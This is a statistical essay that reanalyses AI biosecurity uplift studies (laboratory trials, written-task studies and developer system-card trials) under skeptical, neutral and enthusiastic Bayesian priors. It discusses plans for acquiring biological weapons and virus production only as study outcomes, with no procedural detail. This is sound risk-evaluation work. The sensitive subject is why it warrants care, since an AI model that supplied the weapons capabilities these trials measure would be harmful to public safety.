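All three readers now conclude that the models probably helped. The conventional analysis gave a p-value of 0.059, so Hong and colleagues had to report no significant difference. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the p-value was 0.025, which is significant. The skeptic's probability of uplift rises only from 93% to 96% for that group, even though the result changes from not significant to significant.

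The cell culture estimate, observed at 1.7 standard errors above zero, stays positive under both informative priors. The skeptical prior is centred on zero, so it can shrink a positive estimate but can't make it negative, and the enthusiastic prior is centred on a positive effect. The core-sequence estimate is only 0.4 standard errors below zero, so the enthusiastic prior easily moves it above zero.

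The size of the effect is uncertain in both cases. Doubling the odds would have raised success at cell culture from 55% to about 71%, just above the observed 69%. Because the estimate is so close to a doubling, even a modest difference between priors changes the probability of reaching it. The data supply three quarters of the total weight, enough to establish the direction of the effect but not its size. The readers would need a much larger sample to agree about size.

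The results for the other tasks, again calculated with the updating formula, are mixed. The last two columns show the probabilities for the skeptic, the neutral reader and the enthusiast, in that order.

| Task | Successes with AI (of 77) | Successes without AI (of 76) | Odds ratio | Any uplift | At least doubled odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | 0.82 | 35%, 32%, 72% | 1%, 2%, 8% |
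| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1.65 | 81%, 86%, 97% | 15%, 34%, 49% |
| RNA quantification | 8 | 5 | 1.65 | 73%, 80%, 96% | 15%, 37%, 55% |

Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the 14 successes against 9 may partly reflect that more people with AI reached that stage. Participants could also choose their tasks. For both reasons, the single-task results are weak evidence of cause and effect. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks, so picking out cell culture because it had the clearest result would overstate the evidence.

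The same priors may not suit every task. They come from forecasts of the whole core sequence, while the designers' sample-size calculation assumed very different effects for its parts. For cell culture, it assumed a rise from 53% to 58%, an odds ratio of only 1.2. For cloning it assumed a rise from 58.5% to 85.5%, an odds ratio of 4.2. The results were the other way round, with the clearest sign of benefit in cell culture and none in cloning. (Hong and colleagues write that cell culture proved much easier than anticipated, but 55% of people succeeded without AI, close to the 53% in their calculation.)

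An anchor of 1.2 for cell culture would make both priors extremely strong, each worth more than 260 successes. The skeptic's probability of uplift would then be 72% instead of 93%, so a skeptic who accepted the designers' modest expectation would still have reason to doubt uplift. The agreement about cell culture therefore depends on a prior that allows for more than a tiny effect.

### Progress through the tasks

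Success or failure is a crude measure when most people fail, because it treats someone who nearly finished the same as someone who never started. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps. The AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of cloning. Active Site's shorter summary covers 17 steps, and the AI arm did better on 16.

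The steps are not independent, because a person can't reach a late step without passing the earlier ones and the same people attempt all the tasks. An early lead can therefore carry through the remaining steps. Such a lopsided result would be overwhelming evidence if the steps were independent, but it is weaker evidence here.

Hong and colleagues avoid this mistake by using only the furthest step each person reached. They fitted a separate Bayesian model to each task, and the models gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. The models used only weakly informative priors, so these probabilities correspond to the neutral reader's, and a skeptic's would be lower.

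AI also seems to have saved time. Over the eight weeks, people with AI succeeded at cell culture an average of about six days sooner (95% confidence interval, one to eleven days). Those who succeeded with AI typically needed three attempts instead of the four needed without it.

For misuse, it's unclear how much partial progress should count. A person who fails at the last step has not made a virus, but might with more time, and a determined attacker wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks. But some early steps, such as starting a task or requesting any materials, required little skill. In the cloning task, people with AI requested materials sooner than the internet-only arm, but not the correct ones. The chatbot may have given them the confidence to begin without improving what they did next.

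Participants' own impressions were also mixed. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm came to think the models helped less than they had believed, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### The pooled model

To get more information from the trial, Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks in a pooled model, which they designed after seeing the results. In the model, each participant has a skill level, and each task has its own difficulty and its own effect of AI. The model assumes that the five effects come from a common distribution, so it moves the estimate for each task toward the average of all five. Estimates for tasks with little data move the most.

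The model estimates a risk ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task, meaning a new task similar to these five, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For the core sequence, it estimates a risk ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability of benefit. The observed risk ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, so the model changes an apparent disadvantage into an apparent benefit.

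Part of the change arises because the model estimates people's chances at each task in the core sequence and then calculates how often they would succeed at all three, instead of using the number who actually did. Virus production was completed by 14 people with AI and 9 without it, and cloning by 12 with AI and 14 without it. Anyone who produced the virus had already succeeded at cell culture, so if success at cloning and success at virus production were unrelated, the risk ratio for all three tasks would be the product of the ratios for those two, 0.85 × 1.54, giving 1.30.

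Four people with AI completed all the core tasks, compared with five without it, although the AI arm had more task successes overall. The number of finishers depends on whether the same people succeeded at every task, and the pooled model treats much of that overlap as luck. The model also moves the cloning estimate closer to the more favourable results from the other tasks.

In the updating formula, a prior could have had the same effect. To turn the observed risk ratio of 0.79 into the published estimate and interval, it would need to be centred on about 1.5 and carry as much weight as about 31 successes, nearly three times the weight of the forecasters' priors. The comparison is rough because the other tasks and the core sequence involve the same people, but it shows how strongly the model's structure influences the result. With priors meant to be weak, the model gives a 78% probability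 of benefit, much closer to the enthusiast's 84% than to the skeptic's 41%.

It is reasonable to accept this influence because it comes mostly from observations of the same people using the same models, which are better evidence than a forecast. A model that explains one laboratory technique well may also explain another well. A count of nine finishers also leaves out nearly everything that 153 people did in eight weeks.

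The main reason to doubt the estimate is that it assumes the tasks are alike. Micropipetting and cell culture supply just over half of the information about AI's effect, because roughly half or more of each arm succeeded at them. Cloning was harder and required different help from the models, and more people succeeded at it without AI than with it. If the models were good at explaining physical procedures but bad at choosing DNA fragments, averaging the tasks would hide a weakness that could stop someone from completing the whole sequence of tasks.

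The data provide little evidence on whether pooling across tasks is justified. Hong and colleagues compared how well four models predicted results left out of the fitting, using a score on which higher is better. The pooled model scored −309.0 and the same model without pooling scored −310.8, so pooling made almost no difference to the predictions. The two models that ignored differences in participants' skill did far worse, at about −363 and −365.

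Hong and colleagues report that the overall estimate was similar in all four models, while the estimates for individual tasks differed. They don't report varying the priors, which they describe as weakly informative. The paper doesn't give the priors' values, though the analysis code is public. In a model of this kind, one prior concerns how much AI's effect differs between tasks, and five tasks provide little information about that. A prior concentrated on small differences would pool the task estimates more strongly than one that allowed large differences.

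A reader can make a rough check by treating the published estimate for a typical task as if it were data and building the skeptical and enthusiastic priors from the forecasters' risk ratio of 2.25. The probability of some benefit is 80% for the skeptic, 85% for the neutral reader and 96% for the enthusiast. The probability that AI at least doubles the success rate is 4%, 13% and 21%, respectively. Under any of the three priors, a reader who accepts the pooled model can therefore conclude that AI probably helped but probably less than doubled the success rate.

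Hong and colleagues conclude that their results likely rule out an average effect on tasks above 2.6-fold. The raw count of finishers happens to give the same upper limit, 2.62, although it is a much less precise measure. But the first limit applies to the average effect on individual tasks, and the second to the effect on the chance of completing them all. A model could make a modest difference to each task and a large one to the chance of completing the whole sequence, because small advantages multiply from task to task.

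### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a much smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

Three of the five people with AI completed the procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The odds ratio is 6, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 100. The pilot provides as much information as about two successes would.

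| First attempt at Los Alamos | Skeptical | Neutral | Enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any uplift | 68% | 89% | 98% |
| Probability that AI at least doubles the odds | 22% | 78% | 78% |

These figures are only a guide, because the normal approximation is unreliable for such small groups. They still show how misleading a neutral prior can be with very little data. After a study in which one group had two more successes than the other, the neutral prior gives a 78% probability that the odds doubled. Under the skeptical prior, that probability rises only from 13% to 22%.

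The result also depends on when success is measured. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had completed the procedure. Laboratory tests then found the intended protein in samples from three people with AI and two without it. The skeptic's probability of uplift is about 60% on either measure. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which would tend to reduce the difference between the groups.

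The researchers accept that the pilot was too small for a statistical test, and argue that uplift studies should focus on describing how people use AI. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Observations like these can help researchers explain why an effect is small and judge whether a better model might increase it, but they can't establish its size.

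### Errors in the models' advice

In an analysis published in November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for such an explanation in the records of the 2025 trial, concentrating on the cloning task. Participants first had to choose suitable DNA fragments and a method for joining them, which is a purely computational problem, and then do the work by hand.

The original analysis seemed to show that choosing materials was easy. Sixty people in the AI arm requested materials, and the researchers recorded 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Since only 12 people later succeeded at cloning, a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

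Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of them correct. They checked laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their final attempt. Twenty-seven of the 60 used the wrong fragments, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore 41%, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied.

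Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that mid-2025 models made at this stage and handle badly written prompts much better. The second improvement could matter a great deal to novices, who may not know how to describe what they need.

The recoding also weakens one part of the evidence that AI helped. The analysis of intermediate steps had counted a request for the correct materials as progress, even when the person had also requested the wrong ones. Some of the apparent progress in cloning may therefore have come from people who couldn't tell which materials to use.

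Of the 29 people in the AI arm who started with a workable plan, 12 (41%) completed the cloning task. If better advice had given all 60 people in that arm a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, against 14 without AI, an odds ratio of about 2.1. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan despite poor advice may have been more capable than the others. Practical skill clearly still mattered, since the other 17 people with a workable plan failed.

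If better advice had also doubled the number of people with AI who finished the core sequence, from four to eight, the result would have been eight against five, the same counts as for RNA quantification, where the p-value was 0.29. A trial of this size could therefore have produced a null result even if the models had improved greatly.

None of this changes the posteriors for the mid-2025 models. A model's bad advice is part of its effect, and people who used those models did fail. Errors that newer models no longer make are a reason to give the 2025 results less weight when judging them. The table shows the core-sequence result when a reader counts the trial in full, at half weight or not at all.

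| Weight given to the 2025 trial | Skeptic: any uplift | Skeptic: at least doubled odds | Enthusiast: any uplift | Enthusiast: at least doubled odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 41% | 4% | 84% | 30% |
| Half | 45% | 7% | 90% | 47% |
| None | 50% | 13% | 95% | 69% |

Given the analysis, an enthusiast can reasonably expect more from a 2026 model than the trial found. But this explanation came after a disappointing result, and a determined enthusiast can nearly always find a reason to discount a trial. The explanation would be more convincing if the next trial found a clear improvement in cloning, where wrong advice did the most visible damage.

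A skeptic whose prior was centred on harm should now move the centre toward zero. A skeptic who thinks laboratory skill is the bottleneck can keep a prior centred on zero, because most people with a workable plan still failed. But the second skeptic can no longer attribute the trial's overall result to practical skill alone, and should probably widen the prior to allow for larger effects from newer models.

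### Newer trials

No newer laboratory trial of comparable size appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the review from September, still relies on the 2025 trial for evidence about novices in the laboratory. The review also reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. A trial would still be needed to show whether novices could follow that guidance.

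METR suggests running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are in place. Results from several models would also help readers judge, rather than guess, how much weight an old trial deserves.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small study of its Beam model. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The plans written with Beam scored lower. The study involved no laboratory work, and because both groups used AI, it did not measure the uplift from either model. Reflection reports that its laboratory trials, intended for more capable models, are at an early stage.

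## Studies of written and computer-based tasks under three priors

Studies of written work are easier to run than laboratory trials because participants need only a computer and a few hours or days. They answer biology questions, write code or draft a plan, and researchers score the results. The effects tend to be larger than in laboratory trials. In one 2026 study, the effect is clear enough that a skeptic and an enthusiast would nearly agree on its size, but they could still disagree about whether a person who wrote a good answer could do the work it describes.

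### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4, the same generation as in the 2025 laboratory trial. The eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") tasks were all relevant to biosecurity and had time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

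Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, psychology or film, answered the multiple-choice and short-answer questions over two months. They alternated between working with AI and without it, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without AI. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, attempted the coding tasks and one long virology problem. Most did a single task, either with AI or without it.

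Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so those with AI were about three and a half times as accurate. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, which treats the odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies, and other authors have repeated the claim.

The AI arm did better on seven of the eight sets. The average score on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments was 28% with AI and 5% without it. On questions about human pathogens, it was 41% with AI and 10% without it. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices usually had up to 90.

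The exception was the long virology problem, where people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. The researchers had given all participants the main scientific paper on the subject. They suspect that the models had less to contribute because participants could read the paper instead of searching for information.

### The effect under three priors

The natural logarithm of 4.16 is 1.43. The confidence interval runs from 0.97 to 1.93 on the log scale, and dividing its width by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.245. The study therefore carries as much information as about 67 successes (4/0.245²). The priors built from the laboratory forecasts are each equivalent to about 11 successes, so the data supply 86% of the total weight.

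| Zhang and colleagues' overall result | Skeptical | Neutral | Enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess of the odds ratio | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 95% credible interval | 2.2 to 5.3 | 2.6 to 6.7 | 2.5 to 6.1 |
| Probability that AI at least doubles the odds | 99% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Probability of an odds ratio above 2.71, the forecasters' anchor | 84% | 96% | 95% |

(The neutral interval differs slightly from the published one, which isn't quite symmetrical on the log scale.)

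The skeptic's probability of a doubling rises from 13% to 99%. The enthusiast's best guess is lower than the neutral reader's because the effect was larger than even the enthusiast had expected.

The skeptical prior would have to be much stronger, with the weight of about 520 successes, for the 95% credible interval to reach an odds ratio of 1. Someone with that critical prior would have been 95% sure in advance that the odds ratio lay between 0.84 and 1.19, which is hard to justify when models already outscore most experts on some of these questions. A prior worth about 70 successes would be enough to make a doubling less likely than not, but it would still have more than six times the weight of the forecasters' prior.

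The anchor comes from predictions about laboratory work, so it isn't ideal for written tasks, but it makes the test harder to pass. Anyone who expected more uplift on written tasks than in the laboratory would choose a larger anchor, and the 5% rule would then make the skeptical prior weaker.

A better reason for doubt is that ten people answered most of the questions. A different ten might have used the models with more or less skill, and a confidence interval can easily understate this variation. If the true standard error were twice as large, the skeptic would still be 99% sure of some uplift but only 67% sure of a doubling.

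The design could also have biased the result. Participants knew when they were working without AI, and they could stop once they felt they were making no progress. The researchers paid the ten participants who answered questions by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, and argue that this gave participants little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no chatbot to help. A skeptical prior reduces biased and unbiased estimates by the same rule, so it can't correct a problem like this.

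The most striking result, which is also the weakest evidence, comes from one coding task with about 15 participants. People with AI averaged 0.78 and people without it averaged 0.17. If the researchers graded the task as pass or fail, these averages would fit 7 successes out of 9 with AI and 1 out of 6 without it, an odds ratio of 17.5. The neutral reader would then put the probability that AI at least doubles the odds of success at 94%, but the skeptic would put it at only 35%.

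### Restating the priors for a score

AI developers usually ask participants for a plan and grade it against a rubric, a list of points that a good plan should cover. This produces an average score for each group rather than a count of successes, so there are no odds to compare. A reader can still use the three priors after changing the measure of effect, the anchor and how weight is calculated.

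A study can express the effect as the difference between the groups' average scores or as their ratio. Developers tend to report the ratio, which depends on how generous the rubric is. Suppose two groups average 25 and 63 points, and the graders give everyone 25 more points for a tidy layout. The averages become 50 and 88, so the difference is still 38 points, but the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.8.

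The anchor has to use the same measure as the effect. Borg and colleagues followed this principle in their software experiment by giving each of its four outcomes its own priors. Nobody seems to have published forecasts of planning scores, so the best available substitute is the forecasters' risk ratio of 2.25 for the laboratory trial. This treats an average score as a success rate, which is a rough assumption. The natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, and dividing by 1.645 gives both priors a standard deviation of 0.49.

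The weight of the data now depends on how much participants' scores vary, so the rule of 4 divided by the number of successes no longer applies. Each source of information gets a weight of one over its squared uncertainty:

posterior mean = (x/SE² + d₀/SD²) / (1/SE² + 1/SD²)

Here x is the observed log ratio, SE is its standard error, and d₀ and SD are the prior's centre and standard deviation. SE² is roughly the sum of two terms, one for each group. Each term is the standard error of the group's average divided by that average, then squared.

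A developer may also publish thresholds for how much uplift would be acceptable. Those belong in the range of equivalence, not in the priors.

### Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4

The planning studies published in 2024 found no significant uplift. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. The research organisation RAND compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model, and found no statistically significant difference. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts the RAND result with clearer signs of uplift in its own trials, and notes that models had improved greatly in between.

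Few other developers had comparable evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers as of July 2025 and lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

That trial appeared in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the report released with the models. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon in a hypothetical scenario. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

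The internet-only group averaged 25% ± 13%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reports an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

Anthropic had judged that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable, while uplift of 5 times would add significant risk. But when the internet-only group averages 25%, even a perfect score by the group using the model gives a ratio of 4, below the upper threshold. Anthropic also offered a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to that threshold. If this means a gap of 80 percentage points, it is also unreachable, because the largest possible gap is 75, and only the threshold of 2.8 could affect the decision.

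The card doesn't define the "±". It could be the standard deviation of participants' scores, half the width of a 95% confidence interval, or the standard error of the mean. The table applies the three priors to the Opus 4 result under each meaning, assuming nine people per group. Each cell gives the probabilities for the skeptic, the neutral reader and the enthusiast, in that order.

| Meaning of "±" | AI at least doubles the average score | AI multiplies it by more than 2.8 |
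|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 75%, 89%, 89% | 10%, 29%, 25% |
| 95% confidence interval | 50%, 79%, 79% | 9%, 36%, 29% |
| Standard error | 22%, 66%, 67% | 5%, 43%, 32% |

These figures are rough because a normal approximation is crude for groups this small. All three readers would conclude that Opus 4 probably raised scores. The skeptic's probability of some increase is 86% if the "±" is a standard error and over 99% otherwise. The probability of a doubling is far less settled. For the skeptic, it ranges from 22% to 75% depending on what the undefined "±" means, and that range is wider than the gap between the skeptic and the enthusiast in any row. *STREAM (ChemBio)* uses this trial as an example of a valuable test that may be of limited use if outsiders can't examine the method.

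Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter level of protection, for Opus 4, but it did rule out the need for Sonnet 4. A reassuring conclusion should have to convince the enthusiast, and by that test the priors mostly support both decisions. The enthusiast still gives a probability of 25% to 32% that Opus 4's uplift is above the 2.8 threshold. For Sonnet 4, the probability is 0.5% if the "±" is a standard deviation, 4% if it is a confidence interval, and 18% if it is a standard error. At 18%, the enthusiast would have reason to object to the Sonnet 4 decision.

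The choice of outcome matters even more than the "±". Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to make the plan fail. If success had meant writing a workable plan, no group would have had any successes. That result would have provided almost no information about the odds ratio, so the skeptic and the enthusiast would have kept their initial opinions.

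### Later system cards

Anthropic's later trials recruited people with doctorates. In November 2025, it asked participants to write a detailed protocol for a difficult virology procedure in a trial for Claude Opus 4.5. It ran a similar trial for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It reported a trial with chemists in June 2026, in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | People with the model | People with internet only | Reported result |
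|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | Average score of 67%, or 1.97 times the internet-only average; 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6 | 4.3 critical failures out of 18; significantly better protocols than with internet only |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 7 | 3 | "Significant uplift", described in words |

Before testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic had said it would treat uplift above 2 times as an important signal, and the observed ratio was just below that, at 1.97. Under a neutral prior, though, an estimate of 1.97 leaves almost a 50% chance that the true ratio is above 2, unless the study is very large. A skeptical prior would make that chance lower, and an enthusiastic one would probably make it higher. Comparing only the observed ratio with the threshold ignores this uncertainty. A developer could instead require a stated probability that the true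 ratio is below the threshold, as the FDA's draft does for drugs.

The Mythos Preview trial also included ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. They averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for the people who had used Opus 4.5, which is older still. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours of work over four days instead of three, which may explain the difference, but so may chance. A gap of one failure between groups of ten isn't enough to rank two models, so the gap of 1.3 between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview is also hard to interpret.

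The chemistry trial had only three people in its internet-only group, so one unusually good or bad chemist would shift the average a lot. Without the scores, a reader can't calculate a posterior.

Some of the newer exercises have no comparison group. Ten biologists wrote scenarios with Mythos Preview, and five teams of three did so with Mythos 5, but nobody attempted the same task with only the internet. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied on experts' ratings and on an exercise in which every team had the model. Seven of the nine participants in that exercise said they couldn't have completed it without AI, which is a useful opinion but doesn't measure uplift.

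*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably doesn't cross the company's threshold for novel weapons. It objects that the decision depends heavily on subjective judgements by a few experts, including just three for chemical weapons. One of the three gave the model the lowest possible uplift rating, while the other two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

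### What a written answer measures

The laboratory trial and Zhang and colleagues' study tested models of the same generation and found very different effects. The log odds ratio was −0.25 for completing the core sequence in the trial and 1.43 for the written and coding tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study. The gap of 1.68 is 2.3 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The participants differed as well as the tasks, but models seem likely to help novices more with written and coding tasks than with laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) treats the two studies as complementary, because Zhang and colleagues' study measures knowledge and design and the trial measures physical work.

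A skeptic can accept every number in Zhang and colleagues' study and still doubt that it shows much about danger. About 80% of the participants with AI asked a model directly for an answer at least once, and models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. The study therefore partly measured the models' own benchmark performance, with participants passing on the answers. This can earn full marks on a test, but it may not help someone in a lab work out why their cells are dying.

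Written tasks also state the problem clearly. The coding task with scores of 0.78 and 0.17 involved designing DNA fragments. In the laboratory trial, where novices had to work out what to ask, nearly half of the people with AI who requested cloning materials used the wrong fragments. The coders' technical backgrounds may explain part of the difference. Anthropic shares some of these doubts and calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations.

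The enthusiast can answer that nobody can carry out a procedure without knowing what to do. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. The pilot was tiny and used basic protocols, but if hands-on skill is less of an obstacle than people think, knowledge matters more, and written tasks measure knowledge. *From Protocol to Pipette* adds that a novice might design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out.

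Changing the prior can't settle this argument. Some share of the uplift on written tasks, measured as a log odds ratio, may carry over to practical work. The table applies several possible shares to the skeptic's and the enthusiast's best guesses after Zhang and colleagues' study.

| Share of the written effect that carries over | Skeptic's odds ratio for practical work | Enthusiast's odds ratio for practical work |
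|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A quarter | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Half | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| All | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The choice of prior makes little difference in any row, but the share of the written effect that carries over to practical work makes a large difference. Scores on written tasks contain no information about that share. If Zhang and colleagues had recruited ten thousand people, both readers would know the written effect almost exactly but could still disagree about practical work as much as before. A developer could therefore mistake the close agreement between their posteriors for agreement about risk.

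Laboratory results provide some information about how much of the written effect carries over to laboratory work. Dividing the core-sequence effect by the written effect gives a share of −0.2, with a 95% interval from about −1.1 to 0.8. For cell culture alone, the share is 0.4, with an interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. Both calculations treat the written effect as exactly known and ignore differences between the participants. They are evidence against all of the effect carrying over, but are compatible with none or most of it carrying over.

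To get a better estimate, researchers would need to give the same people a written task and the matching laboratory task, then measure how well success at one predicts success at the other. *From Protocol to Pipette* proposes testing the other route, in which skilled staff or machines carry out designs that novices produced with AI, by measuring the physical result.

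## When the data are too sparse to settle the matter

After a study with few successes, a skeptic and an enthusiast may disagree almost as much as they did before it. Simple arithmetic can show when this has happened, and designers can do much of it before recruiting anyone. The 2025 laboratory trial is a good test case because only 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core sequence.

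### Weighing the data against the priors

The quickest check is to compare the weight of the data with the weight of each prior. For the core sequence, the data have the weight of about 8 successes, and the skeptical and enthusiastic priors each have the weight of about 11. Because the data weigh less than either prior, the enthusiast's best guess after the trial is closer to the forecasters' odds ratio than to the observed one.

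A designer can estimate the weight of the data in advance. If n people take part and both arms succeed at about the same rate p, the data have a weight of roughly:

n × p × (1 − p)

With 153 people and a success rate of 5.9%, the data have a weight of about 8. If half of the participants had succeeded, the weight would have been 38. Hong and colleagues' planning assumptions implied a weight of about 28, so the trial supplied less than a third of the information they had planned for. At the success rates they saw, they would have needed about 200 people for the data to weigh as much as one of the priors.

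### The gap between the two posteriors

The skeptic and the enthusiast hold equally strong priors, so the distance between their best guesses shrinks by a simple rule:

gap after = gap before × n₀ / (n₀ + m)

Here n₀ is the weight of each prior and m is the weight of the data. The gap before the trial was the anchor itself, a log odds ratio of 1.00. Afterward it was:

1.00 × 10.9 / (10.9 + 8.4) = 0.56

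The enthusiast's best guess of the odds ratio is therefore still almost 1.8 times the skeptic's. This gap depends only on the weights, so it would have been about as wide if the same number of successes had favoured AI.

In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same rule when they predict how often an AI system will succeed on a new benchmark. They give their prior a weight of only two observations, so 31 test results remove 94% of any initial disagreement. Removing that much disagreement between the skeptic and the enthusiast would take data with a weight of about 170 successes. Ergun and colleagues also caution that fast convergence does not protect against an unrepresentative sample, which would lead both readers to the same wrong answer.

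| Result | Weight of the data | Share of the disagreement removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos pilot, first attempt | 2 | 15% | 0.85 |
| Core sequence | 8 | 44% | 0.56 |
| Molecular cloning | 21 | 66% | 0.34 |
| Cell culture | 35 | 76% | 0.24 |
| Zhang and colleagues' written and coding tasks | 67 | 86% | 0.14 |

Suppose a designer wants to cut the gap to 0.2, which would put the two best guesses within about 22% of each other. Solving the rule for m gives:

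m = 10.9 × (1.00 / 0.20 − 1) ≈ 44

That is 5.2 times the weight of the core-sequence data, so at the same success rates the trial would have needed about 790 people, of whom about 47 would have finished. If the odds ratio had again been 0.78, the skeptic would have put the probability of uplift at 23% and the enthusiast at 50%. They would still have disagreed about whether AI helps at all, but they would have agreed closely enough for most decisions about safeguards, because the enthusiast's probability that AI at least doubles the odds would have fallen to 0.5% and the skeptic's would have been even lower.

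### Results that would have persuaded each side

Another way to test a study is to ask what it would have had to find to be convincing. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed this in 1950 as the "device of imaginary results". *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* describes his example of someone who claims to have extrasensory perception and tries to guess random digits from 0 to 9. Each correct guess is ten times as probable if the power is real as it would be by chance. A person who would be won over by 20 correct guesses in a row, but not by 19, must have started with odds of about 1 in 10^20 that the power is real. People can use the device to work out the strength of a belief they could not have stated directly.

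In the laboratory trial, 5 of 76 people succeeded without AI. Given that result, the skeptic's probability of uplift would have reached 95% only if at least 15 of the 77 people with AI had succeeded. Fifteen successes would have meant an observed odds ratio of 3.4, well above the 2.71 that the forecasters expected. A true odds ratio of 2.71 would have produced about 12 successes on average, and 12 would have brought the skeptic's probability only to 90%. The trial was therefore unlikely to convince the skeptic even if the forecasters were right about the size of the effect.

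The trial's own test, a one-sided Fisher's test at the 5% level, was slightly easier to pass. About 13 successes with AI would have been significant.

The enthusiast's side of the test is more troubling. Even if none of the 77 people with AI had succeeded, the worst possible result for AI, the updating formula would still have given the enthusiast an 81% probability of uplift. That figure is wrong, but the correct one isn't very reassuring either.

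### Why zero successes need exact methods

The standard error of a log odds ratio includes one divided by each count, so it becomes infinite when a count is zero. Analysts often avoid this by adding half a success and half a failure to each arm. For 0 of 77 against 5 of 76, the adjusted log odds ratio is −2.48, with a standard error of 1.49. The updating formula then treats the data as a very imprecise estimate, equivalent to fewer than two successes, and the enthusiast's prior easily outweighs it.

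The actual likelihood is asymmetric, unlike a normal curve. It rules out very little where AI lowers the odds of success, because zero successes are about as likely if AI cuts the odds to a hundredth as if it cuts them to a thousandth. But it falls steeply where AI raises the odds.

An exact calculation takes the five successes as given and finds the probability that all of them would fall in the internet-only arm. That probability is 2.8% if AI made no difference and about 0.13% if the odds ratio was 2.71, the forecasters' effect. The data are therefore about 22 times as probable under no effect as under the forecasters' effect. The adjusted normal approximation gives a ratio of only about 4.

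| Enthusiast's belief after 0 of 77 with AI and 5 of 76 without | Normal approximation | Exact, using only the split of the five successes | Exact, with every internet-only success rate equally plausible beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any uplift | 81% | 54% | about 45% |
| Probability that AI at least doubles the odds | 37% | 10% | about 6% |

The two exact methods give different results because they make different assumptions about the success rate without AI, which is hard to estimate precisely from five successes. Both show that the approximation is badly wrong. Under either method, if everyone with AI had failed, the enthusiast would have ended up close to even odds on whether AI helps. With so few successes in the internet-only arm, no result could have convinced the enthusiast that AI doesn't help.

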